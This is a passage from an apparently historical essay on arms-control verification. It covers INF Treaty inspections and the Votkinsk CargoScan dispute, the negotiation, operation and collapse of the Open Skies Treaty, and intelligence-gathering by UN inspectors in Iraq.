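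Once a government had removed the missiles from a base, demolished the structures that supported them and stopped all related work, it declared the base closed. The other side then had 60 days to make a "close-out" inspection. In the autumn of 1988 one American team watched missiles being destroyed at two Soviet sites and then checked an empty SS-12 base near the Pacific. The whole trip covered about 37,000 kilometres and took five weeks.

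### The yearly quota

A side could move missiles back to an empty base, so the treaty also gave each side a yearly allowance of short-notice visits, on the same timetable as the others. Each side could make 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of 185 over the thirteen years to 31 May 2001. A team could choose any listed site, open or closed, except the missile factories and the places where missiles were destroyed. A side could use no more than half of its yearly visits in any one allied country.

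According to the On-Site Inspection Agency, each side had made 105 short-notice visits by June 1994, the full number the treaty allowed for the first six years.

The quota gave no right to search anywhere else, so Washington still had to rely on satellites and spies to find missiles hidden at unlisted sites. In 1988, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, the agency's first director, told an interviewer that his teams came back with more confidence about "that particular site", but that the treaty did not allow inspection anytime and anywhere.

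### Watching the factory gates

The treaty also provided for portal monitoring, a permanent watch on what left a factory. The Americans needed it at Votkinsk because the plant would go on assembling the permitted SS-25, whose first stage (a section with its own engine) looked like that of the banned SS-20. The SS-25 had three stages and the SS-20 had two, and the SS-25's second stage was 20 centimetres longer, at 3.07 metres compared with 2.87. Each missile left the factory in a closed canister inside a railway wagon, and the canisters were similar in size and weight, so satellite photographs could not show which missile a wagon carried.

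Up to 30 Americans lived outside the Votkinsk plant from July 1988, and up to 30 Soviet inspectors watched the Hercules factory at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II until 1987. The American post had a practical purpose, but because Magna had already stopped making those motors, the Soviet post existed largely to give both sides equal treatment.

The inspectors at Votkinsk watched the road and railway day and night and walked the 4.7-kilometre fence, but they could not enter the factory. They measured every wagon that came out if it was large enough to hold a banned missile. Eight times a year, they could pick a missile and have the Soviets open its canister for them to look inside.

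Eight openings a year would have deterred large-scale cheating better than small-scale cheating. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 missiles left the plant in a year and one was a disguised SS-20. If the Americans chose eight at random, they would have a 16 per cent chance of opening its canister. If ten of the 50 were SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would rise to about 86 per cent.

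The Americans wanted to check every missile with an X-ray machine called CargoScan. A cable would pull the wagon carrying the missile through the beam, and the image would show the length and diameter of the missile's second stage, which was enough to distinguish an SS-20 from an SS-25 without opening the canister.

These arrangements also limited what the inspectors could learn about weapons that the treaty allowed. The Americans stayed outside the fence at Votkinsk, where they could count and measure the missiles that left but could not see how Soviet workers built them. They lived in a compound of about two and a half acres, which they could leave only with an escort and after asking a day ahead. In Utah, 400 to 500 vehicles left the plant each week. Soviet inspectors could examine cargo only if it was at least as large as the first stage of a Pershing II, a limit at first set at 3.68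 metres long and 1.02 metres across. The limit mattered to the Americans because the company's Utah works also made motors for the MX and Trident, long-range missiles that the treaty did not cover.

The SS-25 caused the same trouble in the field, because the Soviet Union converted some SS-20 bases to house it. An inspector there might have to decide which missile was inside a closed canister on a launch vehicle. The negotiators made use of the fact that the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, and three warheads give off a different pattern of fast neutrons from one. In the summer of 1989, an American team took readings at one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base. By comparing their own readings with these, later inspectors could identify the missile from outside the canister, without seeing the warhead or learning how it was made.

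Up to six times a year, the United States could also ask to view a Soviet base for truck-mounted long-range missiles by satellite. Within six hours, Soviet crews had to open the shelter roofs and move the missiles on their launchers into the open, where they had to stay until twelve hours after the request. This right lasted three years at most, because both governments expected a treaty on long-range weapons to replace it.

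### The dispute over the X-ray machine

CargoScan was not ready when the Americans arrived at Votkinsk. Soviet officials had to approve its technical documents and Soviet engineers had to put up the building, so the Americans could not install the last of the equipment until January 1990. In December 1989, the two governments had signed a detailed agreement on how to use CargoScan. American experts tested the machine and declared it ready.

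In late February Soviet officials raised new objections, questioning how the machine would store its data on magnetic tape, how the two sides would operate it together, and whether the X-rays were safe. The question about tape suggests they worried about what American analysts might later learn from the recordings. But it was also reasonable to want safety rules before anyone X-rayed a missile.

On 1 March a wagon carrying a missile came out of the plant. The Americans measured it and asked to scan it, but the Soviets refused. The two sides agreed to move the wagon into a building inside the American compound, where inspectors kept it in view while officials in both capitals discussed the problem. On the evening of 9 March the plant's managers announced that they were taking the wagon away. The American commander protested that the Soviet Union was denying a treaty right. He had photographs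 taken and asked the Soviets to open the canister, which they did. Two more wagons carrying missiles left unscanned the same day.

The inspectors looked inside one of the three canisters but only measured the other two wagons by hand. They could not tell from those measurements whether a stage inside was 20 centimetres too short. Nothing in Harahan's account suggests that either of those two missiles was an SS-20, but the United States had insisted on the machine so that it would not have to take this on trust.

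James Baker, the secretary of state, protested to Shevardnadze. The two governments then sent experts to Votkinsk, where they spent five days going through the procedures with the people there. They agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let the Americans take the measurements they needed. By the end of March the machine was scanning missiles.

### What the inspectors found

The table gives the number of inspections by June 1994, from the On-Site Inspection Agency, leaving out the factory posts.

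| Type of inspection | By American teams | By Soviet and Russian teams |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 117 | 34 |
| Destruction of missiles and equipment | 137 | 109 |
| Close-out | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice | 105 | 105 |
| **Total** | **459** | **275** |

The agency's own text gives slightly lower totals, 452 and 270, and baseline figures that are each three higher than Harahan's, but these differences are too small to matter. The Americans made more visits mainly because there were four times as many Soviet sites to check.

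Most of the discrepancies Harahan describes were minor. At an air base in Arizona, Soviet inspectors noticed that some cruise missile canisters were 20 inches shorter than those in the official photographs, and that some training missiles did not match the others. They wondered whether the United States had more models of the missile than it had declared. Stephen Boyd, the American officer who escorted them, recalled spending about an hour explaining that the training missiles served different purposes. The Soviet team noted the variation in its report but did not record it as an unresolved question.

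A more serious problem came to light in 1990, though not through inspections. East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had their own SS-23 missiles, which Moscow had supplied before it signed the treaty and had not mentioned in the talks. The treaty covered only American and Soviet missiles, so these were not on the Soviet lists, and American inspectors had no right to look for them at the bases of Moscow's allies. The US arms control agency sent Congress a special report on the matter in September 1991.

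Neither side seems to have lost many secrets through inspection. Shevardnadze wrote in his memoirs that he had not heard "a single complaint" that it had compromised anyone's security. He had championed the policy and had good reason to say so, but the American services, which had feared Soviet spying, also kept admitting inspectors.

Inspection cost little by military standards. Early estimates put the agency's needs at up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year, or about 0.04 per cent of the Pentagon's 1987 budget. The agency had only 241 people at the end of 1990, when the INF Treaty was still most of its work. The contract for technicians at Votkinsk was worth $1.8 million, and housing for the Soviet inspectors in Utah cost $1.6 million. Transport took a lot of effort, with American military aircraft flying in and out of Moscow almost every day in July and August 1988.

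### How the two governments handled disputes

An inspector with a question first asked the escort. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the inspector wrote the question into the report and attached a photograph, and officials at home decided whether to pursue it. They could take it to the Special Verification Commission, a joint American and Soviet body that met in Geneva, usually in private. Either government could call a meeting, but the commission had no judge and no power to impose a decision, so it could settle a question only if both sides agreed.

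Much of the commission's work consisted of filling gaps in the treaty. Its first session opened within days of the treaty taking effect and approved inspection procedures that experts had worked out that spring. Its agreement of December 1989 set out what equipment inspectors could bring, how they should measure missiles leaving Votkinsk, and how CargoScan should work. The dispute two months later showed that detailed rules could not prevent a refusal. Settling it required a protest from Baker and a visit by experts to the factory, although an American who also served on the commission led one of the two delegations.

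The commission also helped the treaty survive the end of the Soviet Union. Six of the new states had sites open to inspection, and four of them, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, took an active part in carrying out the treaty. According to the U.S. Department of State, the commission dealt with who would pay for inspections, where teams would enter the new countries, and how to monitor new missiles leaving Votkinsk. American inspectors were still at the plant in 1994.

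### Why a ban is easier to check than a ceiling

A total ban on missiles is easier to check than a limit, because any missile an inspector finds is a violation. To check a limit, inspectors need an accurate list of the missiles at every base and prompt reports of every move. For example, if a treaty allows a country 100 missiles and it secretly has 120, spread evenly over ten bases, an inspector who visits one base will find 12. This proves nothing unless the government has declared how many should be there, because the other bases might have fewer. Even if it has declared ten at each base, it can say that two have just arrived from somewhere else, unless it has to report moves promptly.

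The INF Treaty worked first as a limit and later as a ban. Until 1991 both sides still had missiles, and the treaty in effect set a ceiling that fell over time. By November 1990, for example, neither side was allowed deployed launchers for more than 171 warheads, which for the Soviet Union meant at most 57 SS-20 launchers. To check compliance with the ceiling, each side had to know what the other had and where. An inspector who found an SS-20 at a base in 1990 had to compare it with the list and the latest notices, whereas by 1992 an SS-20 at any base would have broken the treaty.

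A ban also removes legitimate reasons for related activity. A country with 100 permitted missiles can train crews, make spare parts and hold test flights, and some of this could also help it maintain a secret force. After May 1991 neither side could do any of this for the banned missiles, so any sign of such work would have suggested cheating.

The CFE Treaty of 1990 set ceilings on tanks, artillery, aircraft and other conventional equipment in Europe instead of banning them. Willford writes that American inspectors had to check how much equipment each country was using and watch the country destroy its surplus. The agency more than doubled in size in 1991, to 517 people, largely to prepare for this work. The comparison with the INF Treaty is imperfect because the CFE Treaty also covered far more weapons, involved 22 countries at the start and had six official languages.

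A ban is harder to check when a permitted weapon resembles the banned one. The Americans needed their post at Votkinsk only because the Soviet Union was still building the SS-25, a permitted missile that resembled a banned one. Under the treaty, if at any time after the second year the Soviet Union stopped assembling such missiles for twelve months, both factory posts had to close until it started again.

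Inspectors must also be able to tell whether a weapon falls under the ban. The INF Treaty defined its missiles by range. A new ballistic missile's range was the longest distance over which its owner had tested it, and a cruise missile's was the distance it could fly before its fuel ran out. Inspectors could identify an SS-20 with a tape measure because its dimensions were on the lists, but they could not measure a new cruise missile and tell how far it would fly. Years later, the dispute over Russia's 9M729 cruise missile was about its range.

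## What did the 1992 Open Skies Treaty add when satellites already existed?

INF inspectors could enter only listed sites, and most European governments had no satellites to watch the rest of Soviet territory. On 12 May 1989 President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's idea of observation flights and proposed extending it to the allies on both sides.

Bush had a political reason for proposing the flights. Gorbachev was making one striking offer after another, and Boulden writes that Bush needed to show that Washington could take the initiative too. In his speech, reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Bush Revives Ike’s ‘Open Skies’ Proposal*, Bush invited Moscow to show that it had nothing to hide. He said the flights would complement satellites, and added in a later speech that satellites did not watch the Soviet Union constantly. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* dismissed his proposals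 as "offers from the past".

Open Skies had started as a bargain between the superpowers. Canada's prime minister, Brian Mulroney, and his foreign minister, Joe Clark, persuaded Washington to include other countries, according to a history by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA). Clark argued in *The New York Times* that only large countries had satellites. NATO and the Warsaw Pact were then negotiating cuts in tanks and artillery, and he thought each government would have to assure its own public, based on its own judgment, that the others were complying.

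Canadian diplomats then promoted the plan in Eastern Europe and Moscow. According to Policy Magazine's *Canada’s Role in German Unification*, Soviet officials were the most sceptical and wondered why they were hearing about it from Canadians rather than Americans. In September 1989 Shevardnadze and Baker accepted the concept in principle and agreed to attend a conference.

### A flight over Hungary

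On 6 January 1990, five weeks before the conference opened in Ottawa, a Canadian military transport plane flew over Hungary at the Hungarian government's invitation. Winkler, Krasznai and Banner's *Aerial Photography, Photogrammetry and Microwave Remote sensing Instruments in the Verification Activities* reports that it flew a large figure of eight covering both Hungarian and Soviet military sites. The plane carried no surveillance sensors. According to Stars and Stripes' *Canadian military plane making open skies test flight in Hungary* (1990), the crew wanted to test the administrative and operational procedures that a treaty would need.

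The flight produced almost no intelligence, but a Warsaw Pact government had let a NATO aircraft fly over Soviet bases while Moscow was still deciding what to accept.

### What divided the negotiators

Twenty-three countries met in Ottawa in February. NATO wanted each country to fly its own aircraft. The Warsaw Pact proposed a common fleet with common sensors, and the Soviet delegation insisted that only aircraft supplied by Moscow should fly over Soviet territory. A host that supplies the plane can be sure it carries no hidden equipment, but the visitors have to trust the host's cameras.

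The Warsaw Pact also wanted fewer flights and a narrower choice of sensors. NATO, for its part, wanted to ban equipment for intercepting signals.

NATO's plan put no part of a member's territory off limits. According to a British Foreign Office memo of March 1990, the allies wanted to open all their territory in North America, Europe and Asia in order to persuade the other side to do the same. Moscow wanted the treaty to cover foreign military bases too, as Bulganin had in 1955.

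NATO proposed that the members of each alliance decide among themselves how to share the pictures they collected. The Warsaw Pact wanted a single centre to process all the pictures and make them available to everyone.

By the end of the Ottawa round, the other Warsaw Pact members were ready to compromise on the main issues. *Soviet Objections Cloud Optimism for Early Accord on ‘Open Skies’* (Los Angeles Times) quotes a source close to the talks who described the Soviet delegation as "somewhat isolated". A second round in Budapest that spring failed over much the same questions. In June a British minister, William Waldegrave, told Parliament that he hoped for an early sign that Moscow would negotiate constructively (Hansard, 1990).

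### After the Warsaw Pact

Negotiators did not meet again until September 1991, in Vienna. By then the Warsaw Pact had dissolved, and hardliners in Moscow had failed to overthrow Gorbachev. The Soviet Union broke up in December. According to the Arms Control Association's *Open Skies Treaty*, the new Russian government agreed in 1992 to open its entire territory.

The treaty let Moscow's former allies request flights of their own. Its first allocation, in an annex published by the Federation of American Scientists, gave Ukraine one flight each over Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland and Romania, and two over Turkey. Russia did not accept the Western plan unchanged. The final text lets a host supply the aircraft and lets every member obtain the pictures. Both provisions resemble Soviet requests from 1990.

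While the talks continued, Hungarian officials made their return visit to Canada. On 16 January 1992 they flew with a Canadian crew in an aircraft fitted with a survey camera and radar. The flight passed over two military bases, two nuclear power stations and a General Motors car plant. The photographs showed details as small as 15 centimetres, and Winkler and colleagues could make out windscreens on parked cars, individual railway sleepers, and the types of aircraft on the ground. The radar images resolved only 6 metres, so the same aircraft appeared as dots.

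Governments signed the treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992. Russia, Belarus and Ukraine did not ratify it until 2000 and 2001, so it entered into force on 1 January 2002. In the meantime, members made nearly 400 test flights, according to *Open Skies* (Dunay, Krasznai, Spitzer and colleagues, 2004), a book for the UN disarmament research institute.

### What the treaty allows

Each member has a passive quota, the number of flights it must accept each year, and an active quota, the number it may make. The active quota cannot exceed the passive one, so a state that wants to make more flights must also be willing to accept more. The United States had a quota of 42, as did Russia and Belarus, which counted as one party. No other member had more than 12. No state may use more than half of another's passive quota. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the example of Spain, which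 has a quota of four, so no country can fly over it more than twice a year.

The *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002) permits four kinds of sensor, all of which must be commercially available to every member. It limits how much detail each can record, measured by the smallest gap at which two objects on the ground still appear separate.

| Sensor | What it records | Finest detail allowed |
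|---|---|---|
| Optical cameras | Black-and-white photographs, originally on film | 30 cm |
| Video cameras | Moving pictures | 30 cm |
| Infrared line scanner | Heat from objects, by day or night | 50 cm |
| Sideways-looking radar | Large shapes, through cloud and darkness | 3 m |

At a resolution of 30 centimetres, an analyst can reliably identify a major weapon such as a tank but cannot study its design. Since a camera records finer detail at lower altitude, the limit also sets a minimum height for each camera. The survey cameras that Winkler and colleagues describe resolve 10 to 15 centimetres from 1,500 metres and 60 to 90 centimetres from 9,000 metres. At that rate, they would have to stay above roughly 3,000 to 4,500 metres, depending on the quality of the film.

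### One flight, from notice to pictures

If Sweden wanted to photograph a Russian tank base while both countries belonged to the treaty, it had to notify Russia and every other member at least 72 hours before arriving. The notice named the crew and gave the approximate length of the flight, but not the route. Russia had 24 hours to reply and say whether it would supply the aircraft. If it did, it had to provide the full set of sensors at the best quality the treaty allowed, unless the two countries agreed otherwise.

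If the Swedes brought their own plane, Russian officials met it and checked that its sensors were still covered. The covers could be opened only from outside, so the crew couldn't take pictures on the way in. The Russians could then inspect the aircraft and its equipment, but had to finish at least four hours before the observation flight.

The Swedes handed over their route at the starting airfield. If they did so at 4 p.m. on Thursday, Russia had until 8 p.m. to accept it or propose changes. It could ask for changes because of dangerous weather, an unusable airfield or a breach of the treaty's rules, but not because the route passed over something secret. Russia had to make even airspace closed for military firing available, if necessary by halting the firing or changing the height or time of the flight. If the two sides had not agreed by midnight, the Swedes could go home without using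 any of their quota.

The plane could take off no earlier than 4 p.m. on Friday, 24 hours after Russia had seen the route. In that time Russia could have moved a missile truck into a shed, but could not have hidden an airfield. The plane had to fly straight between the points on its plan and could not circle over anything. Russian monitors sat on board, some of them at the sensor controls. The crew could not transmit pictures from the air and had to finish by noon on Monday, 96 hours after arriving.

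Officials from both countries then watched as the film went into sealed containers. If Russia arranged the developing, the laboratory had three days to finish; if Sweden arranged it, Sweden had ten days after leaving Russia. The other side could send two people to watch each step. Sweden kept the original negative, and Russia could take a complete copy. Within a week of leaving, Sweden sent every treaty member a report of where and when each sensor had run. Any member could then request copies of the pictures.

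### What each party gained

The United States and Russia gained least from the treaty's aerial pictures, because both had satellites that could photograph the other without notice. But Russia gained the right to take close-up pictures of North America. The first formal treaty flight over Canada was in September 2004, when a Russian Tupolev flew from Ottawa to Winnipeg at 8,000 to 9,000 feet, according to the Government of Canada's *Treaty on Open Skies* (2010).

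The treaty gave most European members a view of Russia that they could not get on their own. Few owned a suitable aircraft, but they could use another member's plane and often flew together, according to the OSCE, the European security organisation that hosts the treaty's commission. Dunay and colleagues argue that sharing the pictures prevented any state from monopolising information the way the owner of a reconnaissance satellite can.

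Governments could also show Open Skies photographs openly. Publishing a secret satellite photograph tells rivals something about the satellite, and the accused state can call the picture a fake. Every member already knew about the Open Skies cameras, so publishing their photographs gave nothing away about them, and the observed country had its own copy. A paper published by BITS (2019), a Berlin research centre, credits the photographs with "a high degree of undisputed authenticity". Members made extraordinary flights over Ukraine during the 2014 crisis.

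Regular contact mattered to all the members, including those with satellites. The Hamburg researchers Alexander Graef and Moritz Kütt, quoted in The Moscow Times (2021), considered the treaty's unique feature to be that officials of both states "can sit together in one aircraft". It is hard to measure how much trust these shared flights created, and they did not prevent the disputes that followed. But members had completed 500 flights by August 2008, according to the OSCE's *500th flight marks milestone in Open Skies treaty* (2008), and more than 1,500 by 2020.

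### Duplicate pictures and vulnerable infrastructure

Critics said that satellites had made the treaty obsolete, which became more true as commercial images improved. In 2004 the best commercial satellites resolved 60 centimetres, while Open Skies cameras resolved 30 centimetres. Companies later sold images at 25 centimetres, so a government with enough money could buy sharper images than the treaty allowed it to take.

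Davis argues in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* that satellites follow fixed orbits and that cloud can block their view. An aircraft can choose its route and, under the treaty, change it to avoid bad weather. But cloud also hampers an aircraft's cameras, and as late as 2021 members were using only photographic and video cameras, not radar, which could have seen through cloud. The stronger argument for the flights is that both governments get copies of the pictures, which doesn't happen when one government buys a satellite picture.

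The Trump administration made the more serious charge that Russia had "weaponized" the treaty to target "critical infrastructure" in the United States and Europe (The Moscow Times, *The Open Skies Treaty*, 2021). The treaty allowed Russia to photograph power stations, because it opened all of a member's territory to observation. Canada and Hungary had included nuclear plants and a car factory in their trial, and Dunay and colleagues list transport networks and industry among what Open Skies pictures could help assess. Members promised to use the pictures only for the treaty's purposes, but nobody could check what Russian military planners did with them.

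The U-2 had posed the same danger to the Soviet Union, but by 2020 Russia's treaty flights over the United States probably added little to it. Russia had its own satellites and could buy sharper pictures of the same power stations. The Americans also knew the route in advance, had monitors aboard and could keep a copy of every frame, so they had an exact record of what Russia photographed on these flights, which they did not have for its satellites.

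### Disputes over access

Most disagreements went to the Open Skies Consultative Commission in Vienna, which decides by consensus. It handled questions about cameras and paperwork well enough, but had less success with disputes over territory.

The treaty bars aircraft from flying within 10 kilometres of a non-member's border. After its war with Georgia in 2008, Russia recognised two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states. From 2010 it used the rule to close a strip of its own territory beside them to flights. Other members still considered both regions part of Georgia, a treaty member, so in their view the rule did not apply. Georgia banned Russian flights in 2012. In 2018 the dispute kept members from agreeing on quotas, and they made no regular flights that year.

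Kaliningrad, a heavily armed piece of Russia between Poland and Lithuania, caused another dispute. In 2014 Russia limited flights there to 500 kilometres, saying that a Polish crew had endangered civil aircraft. The United States and others called the limit a violation. A standing limit on one region is hard to reconcile with the treaty's right to observe any point, although a host may raise safety problems with a particular route. Janes also reports an American complaint about access to a refuelling airfield in Crimea, which Russia had seized from Ukraine.

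In 2017 the United States retaliated by limiting the length of Russian flights over Hawaii and ending overnight accommodation at two air bases. Russia then reduced the number of airfields that Americans could use. In 2019 Russia refused a Canadian and American flight over a military exercise, citing safety and saying that Washington had turned down a different time for the flight.

The State Department had reported serious concerns about Russian compliance since 2005, but did not formally accuse Russia of violating the treaty until 2018, in the first report written entirely under Trump. Most members thought Russia had broken the rules, but the treaty still operated. In February 2020 Russia let an Estonian, Lithuanian and American team fly 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad.

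### Two withdrawals

On 21 May 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would leave the treaty in six months unless Russia returned to full compliance. Ten NATO members, including France and Germany, and two partner countries said they shared its concerns about Russia but regretted the decision and would keep applying the treaty. A group of retired European commanders and defence ministers warned that Russia would still be able to observe American forces in Europe, while the United States could no longer fly over Russia. The United States left on 22 November.

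Russia feared the opposite imbalance, that the United States would keep seeing pictures of Russia through its allies while closing its own skies. Only members had a right to copies, but Russia could not tell what NATO governments passed to one another. Graef writes in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* that Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov demanded written promises that the allies would not send data on Russia to the United States and would keep American bases on their territory open to flights. On 22 December 2020 Russia gave the other members until 1 January to agree. Sixteen European states rejected the deadline but offered to keep talking in the commission. Two weeks later Russia announced it would begin withdrawing.

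Russia said it might stay if the United States came back. As a candidate, Joe Biden had condemned the American withdrawal, but rejoining would normally have required a two-thirds vote in the Senate. In March 2021 his State Department told allies that returning to a treaty Russia was violating would send the "wrong message". The administration gave Russia its final refusal on 27 May, and Russia left on 18 December.

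### The members that remain

The treaty still has 32 members, and its commission meets monthly in Vienna, according to the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*. But nearly a third of all flights had gone over Russia and Belarus, and Canada had made more than half of its flights there. NATO members do not fly over one another, which leaves few countries worth the cost of a flight. In the Arms Control Association's *Members Discuss Open Skies Treaty After Russia Withdraws*, the researcher Katarina Kertysova argues that observing Ukraine, Georgia, and Bosnia and Herzegovina still has value.

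Belarus remains a member but has no observation aircraft because it relied on Russia's. At a review conference in October 2025, its delegate said the two withdrawals had cut the treaty's area by 80 per cent, according to the state news agency BelTA (2025). He added that Belarus had asked Germany and Romania about leasing a plane, and that they had replied that the military and political situation made such talks impossible.

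Germany had meanwhile bought an Airbus A319 with optical and infrared sensors. When the plane began certification flights in 2021, Fiorenza (2021) wrote in Janes that Germany expected it to fly 20 missions a year. Bosnia and Herzegovina still receives observation flights. France, Germany, Croatia, Hungary and the Czech Republic scheduled a joint flight there for July 2025, according to FENA's *Observation flight over BiH under 'Open Skies' Treaty scheduled for July 21–25* (2025). The Bosnian defence ministry announced another for the second week of September 2026, according to FENA's *Open Skies observation flight over BiH scheduled for September 7–11* (2026).

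## Did inspection replace spying?

The United States and the Soviet Union kept spying on each other with satellites, listening stations and agents after they accepted inspection. The treaties that admitted inspectors also protected the satellites.

### What the treaties protected

The INF Treaty covers inspectors in one article and national technical means in the next. In the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *INF Treaty Text*, Article XII repeats the 1972 promises not to interfere with these means or conceal weapons from them, though crews could keep missiles under cover at their bases during normal training and maintenance. The same article required the Soviet Union to open the roofs of its missile shelters on request, so American satellites could observe more than they had before.

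START went further in 1991. Its text, in NTI's *START 1 Treaty*, extends the ban on concealment to test ranges, where neither side could hide which missile belonged to which launcher. It also dealt with the coded missile tests that had caused so much trouble under SALT II by requiring each side to broadcast all the measurements from a test flight. Neither side could encrypt or jam the broadcasts, send them in a narrow beam, or drop the recordings in a capsule, as Soviet engineers had reportedly planned to do in the 1970s. After the flight, each side had to give the other tapes of the broadcast and data to help interpret them. The treaty exempted up to eleven test flights a year from the bans on encryption and capsules. For its other flights, Moscow gave the United States information that the Americans had once tried to pick up from stations in Iran.

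New START, signed in 2010, kept the promises about satellites and concealment almost unchanged, according to the text in NTI's *New START Treaty*. Its rules on test data were looser, and the two governments would exchange only as much as they both agreed on.

### Satellites count silos, inspectors count warheads

According to the Congressional Research Service, Washington and Moscow used their own means to collect most of the information they needed to verify these treaties, and used inspections to confirm the data the other side had supplied.

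Warhead counting is a good example of how the two methods fitted together. Satellites could not count warheads, so START credited every missile of a given type with a fixed number, whatever it actually carried. The resulting totals became badly inflated. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that the last START data exchange, in July 2009, listed more than 5,900 deployed American warheads, while the Pentagon put the true figure below 2,200.

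Under New START, each government declared the actual number of warheads on each missile, and visiting inspectors could choose a missile and check. If Russia had declared one warhead on a missile and the inspectors had found three, they would have caught a violation that no satellite photograph could show. If they had found one, American analysts would have had a little more reason to believe the figures for the silos nobody had opened.

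Intelligence could also help inspectors decide which bases to visit. New START allowed each side at most 18 inspections a year, and a team that had seen unusual activity at a base in satellite pictures could go there. In the treaty's first eleven months, the United States made 16 inspections and Russia made 17. James Clapper, the American director of national intelligence, supported the treaty on intelligence grounds alone. "We're better off with it," he said, in remarks that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reproduces.

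Thomas Halsted, a former spokesman for the US arms control agency, had been much more doubtful about inspectors. In *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* (1988), written as the Senate prepared to consider the INF Treaty, he called inspection "oversold". He expected satellites and electronic eavesdropping to supply the reasons for any short-notice visit. If the inspectors then found nothing, Washington might decide that the Soviets had hidden the evidence, and trust them less. Gerard Smith, who negotiated the ABM Treaty, had once testified that he would choose technical means over on-site inspection for a similar reason. Halsted thought Moscow would comply because it had no motive to cheat. The SS-25, which the treaty allowed, could hit any target the SS-20 had covered.

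Halsted was writing six months before the first inspection, and the INF visits did not go as he feared. Both sides used their full allowance of short-notice visits through 1994, which suggests that they treated the visits as routine checks rather than accusations. A suspicious satellite picture of an unlisted site also could not have led to a visit, because the treaty gave no right to inspect unlisted sites. But he was right that monitoring would still rely mostly on satellites, and his warning about inspectors who find nothing came true in Iraq.

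### The United Nations inspectors in Iraq

American and Soviet inspectors were open about working for their own governments. In Iraq the inspectors were supposed to work for the United Nations.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to oversee this, with the International Atomic Energy Agency handling the nuclear part. Inspectors had the right to go anywhere at any time. Most were on loan from governments, which paid them.

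Inspectors in Iraq depended on intelligence because Iraq gave false declarations and hid material. The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) reported that the inspectors' successes had always begun with a lead, such as a defector's tip or a satellite photograph, and that they were running out of leads.

Some of the spying that followed is well established. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that in 1996 and 1997 inspectors used commercial scanners to intercept the coded radio traffic of Saddam Hussein's innermost security forces. UNSCOM's leaders knew about the operation and wanted it, because the same forces were hiding weapons from the inspectors. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the United States passed on what was relevant to disarmament and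 kept the rest. The Clinton administration confirmed that it had supplied the equipment. Officials described what they learned about the regime as a by-product, and blamed Iraq for using the same people to protect Saddam and hide weapons. Press reports went further, saying the information had helped Washington choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998.

A more damaging report followed in March 1999. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and in 1996, with Iraq's consent, it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N*, reported that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas in them to pick up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. UNSCOM's leaders had not been told about the antennas. The messages had little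 to do with banned weapons, and one inspector said the commission had no interest in an Iraqi army corps's "troop rotation policy".

Gellman relied on documents and unnamed officials. Rolf Ekeus, who had led UNSCOM until 1997, said, "I think it can't be true." He pointed out that the relays stood in the open and that Iraqi counterintelligence officers kept taking them apart. An American official had categorically denied in January that the United States put its own agents on UN teams, but in March government spokesmen would not repeat the denial. That refusal makes the report more believable, though the US government never confirmed it.

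Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and had once temporarily barred Americans from the teams. It stopped inspections on 5 August 1998 and camera monitoring on 31 October, months before any of these reports appeared, so the reports did not cause the ban, but they made it easier for Iraq to maintain. Time wrote that Saddam's protests "got a boost". Russia called for the Security Council to abolish UNSCOM, and in December 1999 the Council replaced it with UNMOVIC. No inspectors returned until November 2002. Iraq resumed work on banned missiles in those years, according to UNMOVIC's review, *Observations and Lessons Learned*.

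Saddam's fear of the inspectors was at least partly justified. The search for hidden weapons brought the inspectors close to the people who protected him, and Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's chairman, accepted that information about conventional weapons could have helped foreign air forces find targets. Soviet leaders had objected to aerial photographs for the same reason in 1955.

### What changed after the spying reports

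In March 1999 an expert panel advised the UN Security Council that the flow of intelligence should be "one-way only". Governments could tell inspectors where to look but should get nothing in return. The panel also wanted the United Nations to employ more of the inspectors itself. UNMOVIC followed most of this advice. It hired its staff on UN contracts, bought its own equipment where it could, and trained a reserve of inspectors from more than 50 countries. Blix said intelligence agencies understood there was "no quid pro quo" (Powell, 2004, *Seeking the Truth*).

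The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, objected that inspectors sometimes need to share what they find. If they find a suspicious machine, for example, they may have to ask the country where it was made who bought it, and that country may want to prosecute the exporter. The institute agreed that governments should not use inspections for unrelated spying, but it thought a ban on all sharing would make inspectors less effective. The two positions can be reconciled, because inspectors can send a supplier a machine's serial number without letting the supplier's government attach an antenna to their radio masts for spying.

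When inspectors went back to Iraq, they could test what intelligence agencies believed. Governments gave them tips about suspected sites. One tip led to a collection of documents, but a scientist may simply have taken them home, Blix explained in the Arms Control Association's *Interview with Hans Blix*. The inspectors found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. The American government took this to mean that Iraq was hiding them, much as Halsted had predicted, and invaded in March 2003. American searchers found no stockpiles after the invasion either. The inspectors had been closer to the truth than the intelligence estimates, but their reports did not change the decision to invade.

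UNMOVIC concluded in its review that it is in many cases a "mission impossible" for a country under inspection to prove that it has nothing left to hide. Iraq had made its own case harder to prove by secretly destroying weapons and records in the 1990s, and so could not later document what had happened to them.

### The 9M729 missile

The right to inspect under the INF Treaty ended on 31 May 2001, although the treaty's ban on missiles continued. After that, the United States and Russia each had to rely on national technical means to check whether the other was obeying the ban.

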